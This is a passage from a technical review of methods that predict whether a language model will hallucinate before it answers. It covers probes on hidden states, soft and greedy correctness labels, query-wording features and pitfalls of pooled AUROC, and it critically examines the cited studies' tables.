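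The ranking transferred better than the probabilities. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as when training also included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for almost every question, which made it less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. A team could try using P(IK) to rank a new kind of query, but would need some labelled examples before treating it as a probability.

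P(IK) also changes with material in the prompt, although Kadavath and colleagues trained it on questions without such material. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. HalluciBot can't distinguish these two cases because its input leaves out the passage.

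Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model can answer or only how hard a question is, using two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model can answer, but the gaps are only about six percentage points.

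They also trained each model to predict the other's success. When predicting B's success, the predictor trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the one trained from A. When predicting A's success, the starting model made no difference. Xiao and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Because fine-tuning might have hidden such an advantage, they also compared five predictors on five target models without any training, and again found none.

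### Labels from a single response

Ji and colleagues kept their model, Llama-2-7B, frozen and covered a much wider range of work: 15 types of task from more than 700 datasets. Their estimator reads the last token's hidden state and computes

H = down(up(h) × SiLU(gate(h)))

where up, gate and down are learned linear layers and SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative values toward zero. The first two layers alone have about 90 million weights, so this network is closer in size to HalluciBot than to a linear probe.

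Ji and colleagues based each query's label on a single response, so their labels, unlike sampled ones, don't measure how often the model would fail. They didn't check the labels against human judgement, citing the expense.

Accuracy averaged 84.3%, with 74.2% for dialogue, 76.9% for translation and 96.0% for converting numbers between formats. Asking Llama-2 whether it could answer worked poorly because its reply was nearly always yes. The accuracies are hard to compare with AUROCs from other studies because accuracy depends on how common each label is, and the hallucination rate varied greatly between tasks.

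The estimator transferred poorly between types of task. After training on question answering, it was 73.3% accurate on unfamiliar question-answering datasets and 65.1% on translation. After training on translation, it was 73.8% accurate on unfamiliar translation datasets but only 37.5% on question answering, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In another test, Ji and colleagues predicted Llama-2's hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B. Across four tasks, accuracy was only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with Llama-2's own states. They recommend using a model's own states, but most of the useful information was also available from a model that hadn't written the answers.

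### Probes that predict disagreement

Correctness labels require reference answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. They drew ten answers per query at temperature 1 and divided the queries into high- and low-entropy groups, using the cutoff that minimized the variation in entropy within the groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a query's group from a hidden state.

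The probes were tested on the model's internal state at two positions: the last token of the query, before any answer exists, and the end of a finished greedy answer. At the end of the answer, the AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It was slightly lower at the last token of the query. Some of the highest figures came from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because they have only two possible answers, so a probe can do well just by detecting the question type.

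Predicting entropy is useful here only if it helps predict errors. When training and test queries came from the same dataset, entropy probes and probes trained on correctness predicted errors about equally well, with average differences of 0.028 or less for each model. When the test queries came from a different dataset, the entropy probes did better by 0.022 to 0.105. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from the hidden state because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

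All the probes in that comparison use the model's internal state at the end of the finished answer, so the comparison is not direct evidence that entropy labels transfer better when a probe has access only to the query. Like semantic entropy itself, probes trained on entropy labels also miss errors that a model repeats in every sample.

### The soft-label attention probe

Miftakhova and Zaytsev combine a frozen model with sampled correctness labels. Their probe also reads every token of the prompt instead of only the last one. Write hⱼ for the hidden state of token j at one layer. The probe learns a list of numbers q and uses it to weight the tokens:

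αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

h̄ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

p̂ = σ(w · h̄ + b)

For example, if three tokens have q · h values of 2, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The linear probe in the comparison weights all tokens equally. This is a serious handicap here because every prompt puts a passage before the question, and the passage's hidden states can't depend on text that comes later. An equal average therefore consists largely of hidden states that contain no information about the question.

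Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[y ln p̂ + (1 − y) ln(1 − p̂)]

where y is the fraction of wrong answers among ten samples at temperature 1. If three are wrong, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.3. A label based on a correct greedy answer would instead push the prediction toward zero.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the P(IK) loss with "right" and "wrong" exchanged. Miftakhova and Zaytsev do not count the 2022 work as strictly pre-generation because, they write, it relies on a proposed answer. That is true of P(True), another method in the 2022 paper, but not of P(IK). Soft labels for predicting risk in advance are therefore not new, but using them with a frozen model and comparing them directly with greedy labels is.

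The experiments cover five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, each with a passage in the prompt. The training sets contain 6,000 to 8,456 queries and the test sets 1,057 to 1,500. These are the AUROCs before generation:

| Dataset and model | Linear probe, greedy labels | Attention probe, greedy labels | Attention probe, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.692 |
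| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.703 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.640 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| **Natural Questions** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.639 | 0.790 | 0.815 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.594 | 0.702 | 0.716 |
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
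| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.588 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.566 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Replacing the linear probe with the attention probe raises AUROC by 0.086 on average, and replacing greedy labels with soft ones adds another 0.027. Changing the probe therefore improves AUROC about three times as much as changing the label. But the linear probe's equal-weight average is an easy baseline to beat. Comparing the attention probe with a linear probe on the last token alone, the position that Ji, Kossen and their colleagues used, would have better tested whether attention is necessary.

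Soft labels raise AUROC in 13 of the 15 combinations and never lower it. The largest gain is for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, but the attention probe trained on greedy labels was unusually weak there and did worse than the linear probe.

The two ties on HotpotQA, at 74.84% for Qwen3.5-9B and 63.29% for Gemma-4-E2B, are odd because probes trained on different labels would rarely rank 1,500 queries equally well to the last published digit. Three more exact ties appear among the HotpotQA probes that read finished answers, but none appear on the other two datasets. Perhaps some results were copied, or the same labels were used twice. It would be safer to treat the tied results as missing than as evidence that soft labels made no difference.

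Miftakhova and Zaytsev didn't train a linear probe on soft labels, so their results don't show whether simpler probes would benefit from them. They also don't separate the effect of using a fraction as the label from the effect of having ten extra answers per query. Training a probe on the majority verdict of the same ten samples would help separate these effects.

On SQuAD, soft labels based on the observed error rate gave an AUROC of 0.795, and those that weighted each sample by its probability gave 0.778. Labels based on how similar the answers were in meaning to the reference, without a yes-or-no correctness check, gave only 0.547 to 0.620.

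Soft labels failed on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.744 with greedy labels to 0.570 with soft ones, below the 0.602 from question length alone. Miftakhova and Zaytsev say soft labels don't help when the answer is a single token, but their proof that the observed error rate is the minimum-variance unbiased estimate also applies to single-token answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the greedy-label attention probe scored exactly 0.500, which is chance level, so the training may have gone wrong on this dataset.

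### Which label does the test use?

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe their test as binary error classification. The only binary label they define is whether the greedy answer is wrong. The test therefore appears to measure how well each probe predicts errors in the greedy answer, even when the probe was trained on soft labels.

Testing on greedy labels strengthens the result in one respect, because the soft-label probe predicted those labels better than the probe trained on them. This may be because the fraction of wrong samples is a less noisy measure of a query's risk.

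But the test doesn't show that the soft-label probe estimates the hallucination rate accurately. Two queries with rates of 0.1 and 0.6 count as equally safe if the greedy answer is right for both. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's objection to greedy training labels also applies to greedy test labels. They don't report calibration either. A direct test would draw new samples for each test query and compare the predictions with the observed error rates.

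### Before or after the answer

A detector that reads the finished answer has more information than a probe that runs before generation. In the same experiments, the best such detector outperformed the best pre-generation probe, and its AUROC was higher by an average of 0.046 on SQuAD, 0.005 on Natural Questions and 0.065 on HotpotQA. The gap varied widely, from 0.139 for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA to a reversal for Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, where the pre-generation probe scored 0.815 and the detector 0.773.

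*HARISSA* (2026) studies when a small model on a user's device should hand a query to a larger one on a server. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, a probe on the device model had an AUROC of 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.92. The comparison somewhat favours the later probe because training also taught the model to predict correctness at the end of its answer.

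A classifier that used only the question's text did worse than the pre-generation probe on every task. Its AUROC was 0.74 on BBH but 0.53 on MedQA. *HARISSA*'s explanation is that difficulty on BBH is visible in the wording, whereas a medical question's difficulty depends on whether the model knows the fact.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that prediction in advance works best when answers are short and constrained. Programming may be an exception. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict whether a model's first attempt would pass a task's tests. After the linear effect of prompt length was removed from the hidden states, the probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. However, the study used only 444 tasks, and each label came from a single attempt.

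Predicting risk after the model has answered can add little computing time. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's uncertainty at each step, and the hidden states. With passages supplied, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.839 on SQuAD and 0.893 on TriviaQA. On 300 answers with human labels, it was 0.874. Generating 100 answers and recording these signals took about 98 seconds, and scoring them took another 0.12 seconds.

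If a system will generate a short answer anyway, there is little reason to rely only on a probe that runs beforehand. An advance estimate is more useful when the answer would be long or take a lot of compute, or when the system has to choose a model or retrieve documents before answering.

### Larger models and unfamiliar subjects

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested larger models with an even simpler probe. They average the last-token hidden states of questions the model answered correctly, do the same for those it got wrong, and subtract:

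w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

They call w the "in-advance correctness direction". A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w from the midpoint between the two averages. The score can rank questions, but it is not a probability.

Six models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, each answered every question once at temperature 0. The team trained the probe on TriviaQA and compared it with a text predictor that used OpenAI embeddings, also trained on TriviaQA, and with the model's own stated confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

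| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text predictor did better than the hidden states for five of the six models on familiar TriviaQA questions, but the hidden states had a clear advantage on most new subjects. The result on new subjects is the best evidence here for using hidden states, because real queries seldom match the training data closely.

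Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say their method generalises better than the alternatives on every new dataset except GSM8K, but their results include two more exceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text predictor was better on Olympic medals (0.622 against 0.586). For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence was better on arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835).

No predictor trained on trivia worked well on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve. P(IK) also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.624. Lugoloobi and colleagues did predict mathematical success, but with linear probes trained on mathematics problems. A direction learned from factual questions seems to carry little information about whether a multi-step calculation will succeed.

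Some of the probe's success comes from predicting refusals. Several models sometimes answered "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong, and those questions had some of the lowest scores. A high AUROC therefore doesn't necessarily mean the probe is good at finding confident errors.

The signal was strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B. It was the only model of that size in the study, so either its size or its training could explain the difference.

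### The cost of access, and the models nobody has tested

Anyone can train a probe on a model with downloadable weights, but for a model offered only as an online service, usually only the company that runs it can.

Each model also needs its own probe and labels. For SQuAD alone, Miftakhova and Zaytsev needed 84,560 sampled answers per model to label the training set. A simpler probe may need fewer queries. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues matched their result from the full 48,540 TriviaQA questions with only 2,560, and got fairly good results with 160. Fitting their probe took less than three minutes on a CPU. Collecting activations from the models took most of the computing time, about 160 hours on GPUs.

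Running a probe takes little time. Ji and colleagues report 0.05 seconds per estimate, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate up to 50 tokens. The model must process the query before the probe can run, which adds no work if the model then answers but is wasted if a router sends the query to another model. A small text predictor avoids that waste. Stopping partway through the network could reduce it, since Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were often among the most informative.

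The largest models in these studies depend on the kind of label:

| Training label | Largest model tested before the answer | Study |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B | Kossen and colleagues |
| Sampled correctness, whole model fine-tuned | An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters | Kadavath and colleagues |
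| Sampled correctness, frozen model | GPT-OSS-20B | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Sampled correctness, attention probe | Qwen3.5-9B | Miftakhova and Zaytsev |

None of these studies tests a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the reported gains from soft labels over greedy ones come only from models with 9 billion or fewer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev expect that the most informative layer may be deeper in larger models, so a team can't assume that a setting chosen on a small model will be right for a large one.

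## What do risk predictors pick up on?

A risk predictor can do well without detecting anything about a particular model's knowledge. If a model is bad at arithmetic, a predictor that recognises arithmetic questions will flag many of its errors. But it can't distinguish trivia questions the model can answer from those it can't, and it may fail when the subject changes. Most predictors probably use information about both the type of question and the model's knowledge, so the issue is how much each contributes.

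### Risk and wording

Watson and colleagues' 2026 study of wording looks only at the query. GPT-4o marked 17 features of each query as present or absent, following written criteria and five worked examples. For example, a query lacks specificity if it leaves out a time, place or scope that would settle its meaning, as in "Tell me about Tesla", which could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. Standard software added four numerical measures: length, number of clauses and two measures of grammatical depth.

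Watson and colleagues then used ordinal regression to relate the features to the triage labels. The regression gives each query a score s by adding up the coefficients of its features, and compares s with two cutpoints, t₁ and t₂:

- odds of "borderline" or "risky" = exp(s − t₁)
- odds of "risky" = exp(s − t₂)

A feature's odds ratio is the factor by which it multiplies both odds when the other features stay the same. Lack of specificity has a coefficient of 0.868, so its odds ratio is exp(0.868), or 2.38. If a query would otherwise have a 20% chance of being risky, lack of specificity raises its odds from 0.25 to 0.60, and its chance to 37%.

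| Feature | Share of queries | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in the chance of "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 18% | 2.38 | +21.2 points |
| Clause complexity | 16% | 1.76 | +10.3 |
| Negation | 4% | 1.36 | No estimate |
| Anaphora (such as "he" with no earlier name) | 22% | 1.24 | +5.9 |
| Words with several meanings | 38% | 1.10 | +1.4 |
| Rare words | 11% | 1.10 | +1.5 |
| Named people, places or organisations | 71% | 1.01 | 0.0 |
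| Query–scenario mismatch | 9% | 0.94 | +3.9 |
| Clear intention | 96% | 0.85 | No estimate |
| Answerability | 93% | 0.33 | No estimate |

The odds ratios come from a fit that ignores which dataset each query belongs to, so a feature that is common in a hard dataset can look riskier than it is. When Watson and colleagues adjusted for dataset and scenario (extractive, multiple-choice or closed-book), answerability was still associated with lower risk, while negation, anaphora and lack of specificity were still associated with higher risk.

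They also refitted the regression with one dataset left out at a time. The main coefficients kept their signs and rough sizes, so no single dataset produces the pattern. But this check doesn't measure how well the regression predicts risk in the omitted dataset. The remaining datasets also differ in difficulty, so a feature could still be a proxy for those differences.

The last column of the table comes from a stricter comparison. For each feature, Watson and colleagues estimated how likely a query was to have it, given the query's other features, dataset and scenario. They then gave more weight to queries that unexpectedly had or lacked the feature, such as a vague query in a dataset where nearly all are specific. This makes the groups with and without the feature more alike in other respects. After weighting, vague queries were still 21 points more likely to be risky, and a second method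 that compared similar queries directly gave 20 points. For clause complexity, the two methods gave 10 and 8 points.

The comparison needs overlap, meaning queries that could plausibly either have the feature or lack it. Watson and colleagues measured overlap as the share of queries with an estimated 5% to 95% chance of having the feature. It was 81% for lack of specificity but only 34% for answerability, so they give no adjusted figure for answerability and treat its odds ratio of 0.33 as an association. This is also sensible because nobody can make an unanswerable question answerable without changing what it asks.

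This overlap measure gives low scores to very common features. About 96% of queries have a clear intention, so even if that feature were assigned at random, every query would have a 96% chance of having it and would fall outside the range. A low overlap score can therefore simply mean that nearly all queries have the feature.

It is also unclear what the adjusted changes measure. Watson and colleagues describe the outcome as either the observed label or the risk predicted by their regression, but don't state which one the published figures use. If the figures use the predicted risk, the adjusted changes partly repeat the regression's coefficients.

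### Where the wording results conflict

In the pooled regression, longer queries have lower odds of being labelled risky, with an odds ratio of 0.81 per unit of scaled length. Among closed-book queries alone, the share labelled risky rises sharply with length. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Watson and colleagues describe their measure as the combined length of the query and its context. Extractive queries come with a passage, so they would be the longest, and only 8% of them are risky. Length in the pooled data may therefore mostly reflect whether GPT-4o had a passage to read.

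The same explanation could resolve a conflict between two measures of clauses. GPT-4o's mark for clause complexity is associated with higher risk, but the parser's clause count is associated with lower risk (odds ratio 0.77). If the parser also counted clauses in the passages, a high count would be another sign of an extractive query. Watson and colleagues instead suggest that richer grammatical structure gives the model helpful context. Repeating the analysis separately for each scenario, with the passages removed, would test both explanations.

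**Query–scenario mismatch.** A query has this feature if, for example, it asks the model to pick an option but gives none. Watson and colleagues list it among the features that increase risk, although its coefficient is slightly negative. On its own, mismatch is associated with higher risk, but it often occurs with lack of specificity. The association disappears once the regression accounts for the other features.

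Part of the confusion comes from their plots, which compare the regression's predicted risk for queries with and without each feature. A feature with a coefficient of zero can show a wide gap there if it often occurs alongside features that do affect the predicted risk. For mismatch, the increase is 3.9 points in the weighted comparison and 1.2 in the matched comparison, so any separate effect of mismatch is small.

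GPT-4o both answered the queries and marked their features. The criteria for answerability include whether the answer follows from "widely-known facts", and GPT-4o may be more likely to call a fact widely known if it can recall that fact. In that case, the answerability mark partly reflects what GPT-4o knows, though the study presents it as a property of the query.

Watson and colleagues assume that marking errors are random, in which case the errors would weaken the associations they found. Errors that follow GPT-4o's gaps in knowledge would instead strengthen them. Having people or an unrelated model mark a few thousand queries would settle which kind of error occurred. The near-identical counts suggest that the study reused GPT-3.5's old labels. If so, the problem is smaller, because the two roles belong to different models.

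Some of the marks are doubtful. One of the worked examples given to GPT-4o marks "Mercury's orbital period is what?" as ambiguous between the planet and the element, but only the planet has an orbital period. The weak result for words with several meanings may therefore reveal little about real ambiguity.

### A good AUROC from averages alone

Information about the kind of query can considerably improve a risk predictor. When Watson and colleagues added a scenario tag to HalluciBot, validation F1 rose by about ten points, even though the tag contains nothing about the individual question.

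The tag is a legitimate signal, because a passage does lower the risk. But the gain comes from recognising a type of task rather than from detecting what GPT-3.5 knows.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 queries from each of two datasets, once per query. A predictor assigns each query the average error rate of its dataset.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
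| Dataset A | 100 | 900 | 0.10 |
| Dataset B | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

To find the AUROC, draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random:

- The wrong one comes from B and the right one from A with probability 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.656. The predictor ranks this pair correctly.
- Both come from the same dataset with probability 0.313. Their scores are tied, so the pair counts as half correct.
- The remaining pairs, with probability 0.031, are in the wrong order.

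The predictor has an AUROC of 0.656 + 0.313/2, or 0.81, and is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC within either dataset is exactly 0.5, and it has no basis for scoring a query from a third dataset.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between groups)

Here λ is the share of wrong–right pairs whose members come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.313, so over two-thirds of the pooled score depends on telling the datasets apart. With many datasets, λ is usually even smaller.

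A pooled AUROC can rank two predictors in the wrong order, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns. Suppose a second predictor has an AUROC of 0.70 within each dataset, and its score distributions for right and wrong answers are each the same in A and B. Its pooled AUROC is then also 0.70. It looks worse than the first predictor, which has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, although only the second can distinguish queries within a dataset.

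Real data show a similar pattern. In the 2026 wording study, ranking queries only by scenario gives an AUROC of about 0.69 for the "risky" label. In HalluciBot's full collection, ranking queries by the average of the set they come from gives about 0.73 for the any-error label. For AI agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.826 from task metadata alone.

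HalluciBot's test AUROC is probably a little above 0.71. Ranking queries by dataset alone, with MathQA as the riskiest, MMLU second and everything else last, would score roughly 0.66 on the same test set. HalluciBot saw few MMLU questions in training, so it may not have learned this ranking. But without separate scores for each dataset, nobody can tell how much of its performance comes from distinguishing queries within the same dataset.

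### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, try to separate the two kinds of information for predictors that read a model's hidden states. They describe several shortcuts:

- **Incomplete answer keys.** The dataset ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that questions about fields of work tend to get a "wrong" label.
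- **Subject.** If a model is weak in history, recognising a history question is enough to predict a higher risk.
- **Question type.** Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right in the dataset Mintaka, but only 40% of questions with numerical answers.

Seo and colleagues measure the combined effect of such shortcuts with Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It is too small to store many facts but good at representing a question's topic and form. They train a classifier on its embeddings to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They then estimate Llama's awareness of its own knowledge by training a similar classifier on its hidden state and subtracting the first classifier's score from the second's.

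They repeat this on harder versions of each dataset, which either remove certain question types or test the classifiers on subjects absent from the training data. The table gives AUROCs. Explain is their own dataset of requests to explain a person, place or work.

| Dataset | Question alone | Llama's hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
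| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, fewer question types | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(For the original versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, the published differences appear to subtract results from another dataset, HaluEval. The last column uses the right baselines.)

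On ParaRel, the clearest case, a small encoder with no access to Llama comes within 0.062 AUROC of the hidden-state probe, so a reported AUROC of 0.888 is weak evidence of self-knowledge. On new subjects, the encoder's AUROC falls close to chance and the probe's drops by 0.185. The probe still does better, so the hidden state contains useful information that the encoder doesn't capture.

Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors rely more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. The evidence for this is mixed. The hidden state's advantage over the encoder grows for ParaRel and HotpotQA, hardly changes for Mintaka, and shrinks by more than half for Explain. A high encoder score also leaves less room for improvement. On ParaRel, the hidden state closes 35% of the gap between the encoder's AUROC and a perfect score for familiar subjects, and 30% for new ones. By that measure,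 its contribution stays about the same when the shortcuts stop working.

The difference also doesn't isolate self-knowledge, because an 8-billion-parameter model may represent the question itself better than Sentence-BERT does, for example by registering how obscure a person is. That would raise the hidden state's score even if the probe detected nothing about Llama's own knowledge. Replacing Sentence-BERT with a stronger text encoder would make the difference more convincing evidence of self-knowledge.

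A much cruder signal sometimes generalizes better to new subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On familiar ParaRel subjects, this had an AUROC of only 0.692, but on new subjects it reached 0.731, ahead of the hidden-state probe. A single confidence score can encode little about a question's subject, which may be why a change of subject harms it less. On new subjects in Explain, however, it scored 0.623, below the probe's 0.686.

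### Predictions on unfamiliar datasets

A predictor can't use dataset averages to rank queries within a dataset it has never seen, so testing on such datasets rules out the simplest shortcut. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* with nine sets of medical questions and five reading-comprehension datasets. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of Gemma-3-4B just before it began its answer. The table gives the within-dataset AUROC, averaged over the test datasets.

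| Predictor and training data | Medical | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, same dataset | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Probe, one other dataset of the same type | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| Probe, all other datasets of the same type | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| Same, using 250 random features | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| Words in the prompt, all other datasets of the same type | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| Prompt length, all other datasets of the same type | 0.520 | 0.516 |
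| Probe, all datasets of the other type | 0.489 | 0.500 |

In reading comprehension, a probe trained on four datasets did as well on a fifth as a probe trained on that fifth dataset. It also beat a predictor based on the prompt's words by more than 0.2, so vocabulary alone can't explain its success. In medicine, its lead over the word-based predictor was only 0.045, and the confidence interval included zero.

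Jafar and colleagues got better results when their probe used only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, even when they chose the 250 at random. They suggest that a probe using all the numbers can rely on the topics and style of its training datasets, which is harder to do with fewer numbers.

No signal transferred between medicine and reading comprehension in either direction. A general sense of "I know this" should have transferred at least a little, although the two tasks also differ in whether the prompt includes a passage and in how the answers are graded. The medical labels came from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker judges in the 900-answer audit, and noise in those labels probably lowered the medical scores. Jafar and colleagues also tested only one small model and one layer.

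Other studies report better transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probe beat a text predictor on most new factual subjects. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA with three small models, and the non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested probes used to decide during reasoning whether to give up, and found good transfer in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

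These successes are mostly limited to one kind of task. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes likewise worked reasonably well on new datasets in a familiar domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in a new domain.

Probe results from one model family also don't reliably carry over to another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on familiar datasets and by 15.2 points on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that guess, on average, on unfamiliar datasets.

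A probe can even do worse than chance on a new benchmark. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while retraining on HaluEval gave 0.99. The 0.99 may call for caution, because in *PARALLAX* (2026) a baseline that used only text embeddings beat a detector based on internal states on HaluEval, which suggests that the benchmark's text gives away many of the labels. *PARALLAX* tested finished answers, but a text-only baseline would also be a useful check on predictors that run earlier.

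Training on several datasets at once seems to help. For Mistral-7B, *The Confidence Manifold* reports gains of 42 and 33 percentage points on two unfamiliar datasets compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. These gains and Jafar and colleagues' results both fit the idea that a probe trained on one dataset learns patterns specific to it, while training on a mixture makes the probe rely on more general ones.

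### The same question, different models

A predictor that passes a test on new datasets may still be measuring general difficulty. Questions about obscure people are hard for every model, so a probe could learn to recognise obscurity and use that to predict risk on any set of trivia. To separate general difficulty from a particular model's knowledge, researchers need to keep the question fixed and change the model.

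In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) would answer a question correctly. The probes used either the model's own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage, much as Xiao and colleagues found with fine-tuned predictors.

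Gemma and Llama were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts success for Gemma usually predicts it for Llama too. Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where shared difficulty does not help prediction.

On these questions, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In an extended comparison that added Qwen3-32B, their advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. They had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects the model's attempt to recall the fact. Mathematical difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any capable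 model can detect.

This is the best evidence that hidden states contain some knowledge specific to the model, but the amount is small. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own states had AUROCs close to 0.5 on these TriviaQA questions, and at most about 0.6 when the researchers chose the best layer. Part of the lead could also come from the way the test handicaps the other model's states, since any sign in them that the other model will succeed now pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

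Many of the disagreements may also be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they will disagree half the time, and no probe can predict which one will be right. Researchers could improve the test by sampling each model repeatedly, selecting questions with hallucination rates of, say, below 0.2 for one model and above 0.8 for the other, and then checking the gap with fresh samples. The remaining disagreements would mostly reflect real differences in what the models can answer.

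A randomised experiment would be even more direct. Researchers could collect thousands of similar facts that a model doesn't know, choose half at random and fine-tune the model on those. Random choice would leave the two halves equally obscure and similarly worded, so a text-only predictor should score about 0.5 at telling them apart. A probe trained on other queries to the fine-tuned model should score higher if it detects whether the model knows a fact. To make sure the probe wasn't just responding to familiar names, the fine-tuning text could also mention the people and places in the other half without giving the answers.

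## Do models fail on the queries that people find hard?

Exam boards and quiz sites record how often people get each question wrong. If language models failed on the same questions, a team could use those records as risk labels instead of sampling. The idea is reasonable, since models often fail on the same questions as each other.

### How exam designers measure difficulty

The share of wrong answers is a crude measure of difficulty because it depends on who took the test. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

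P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

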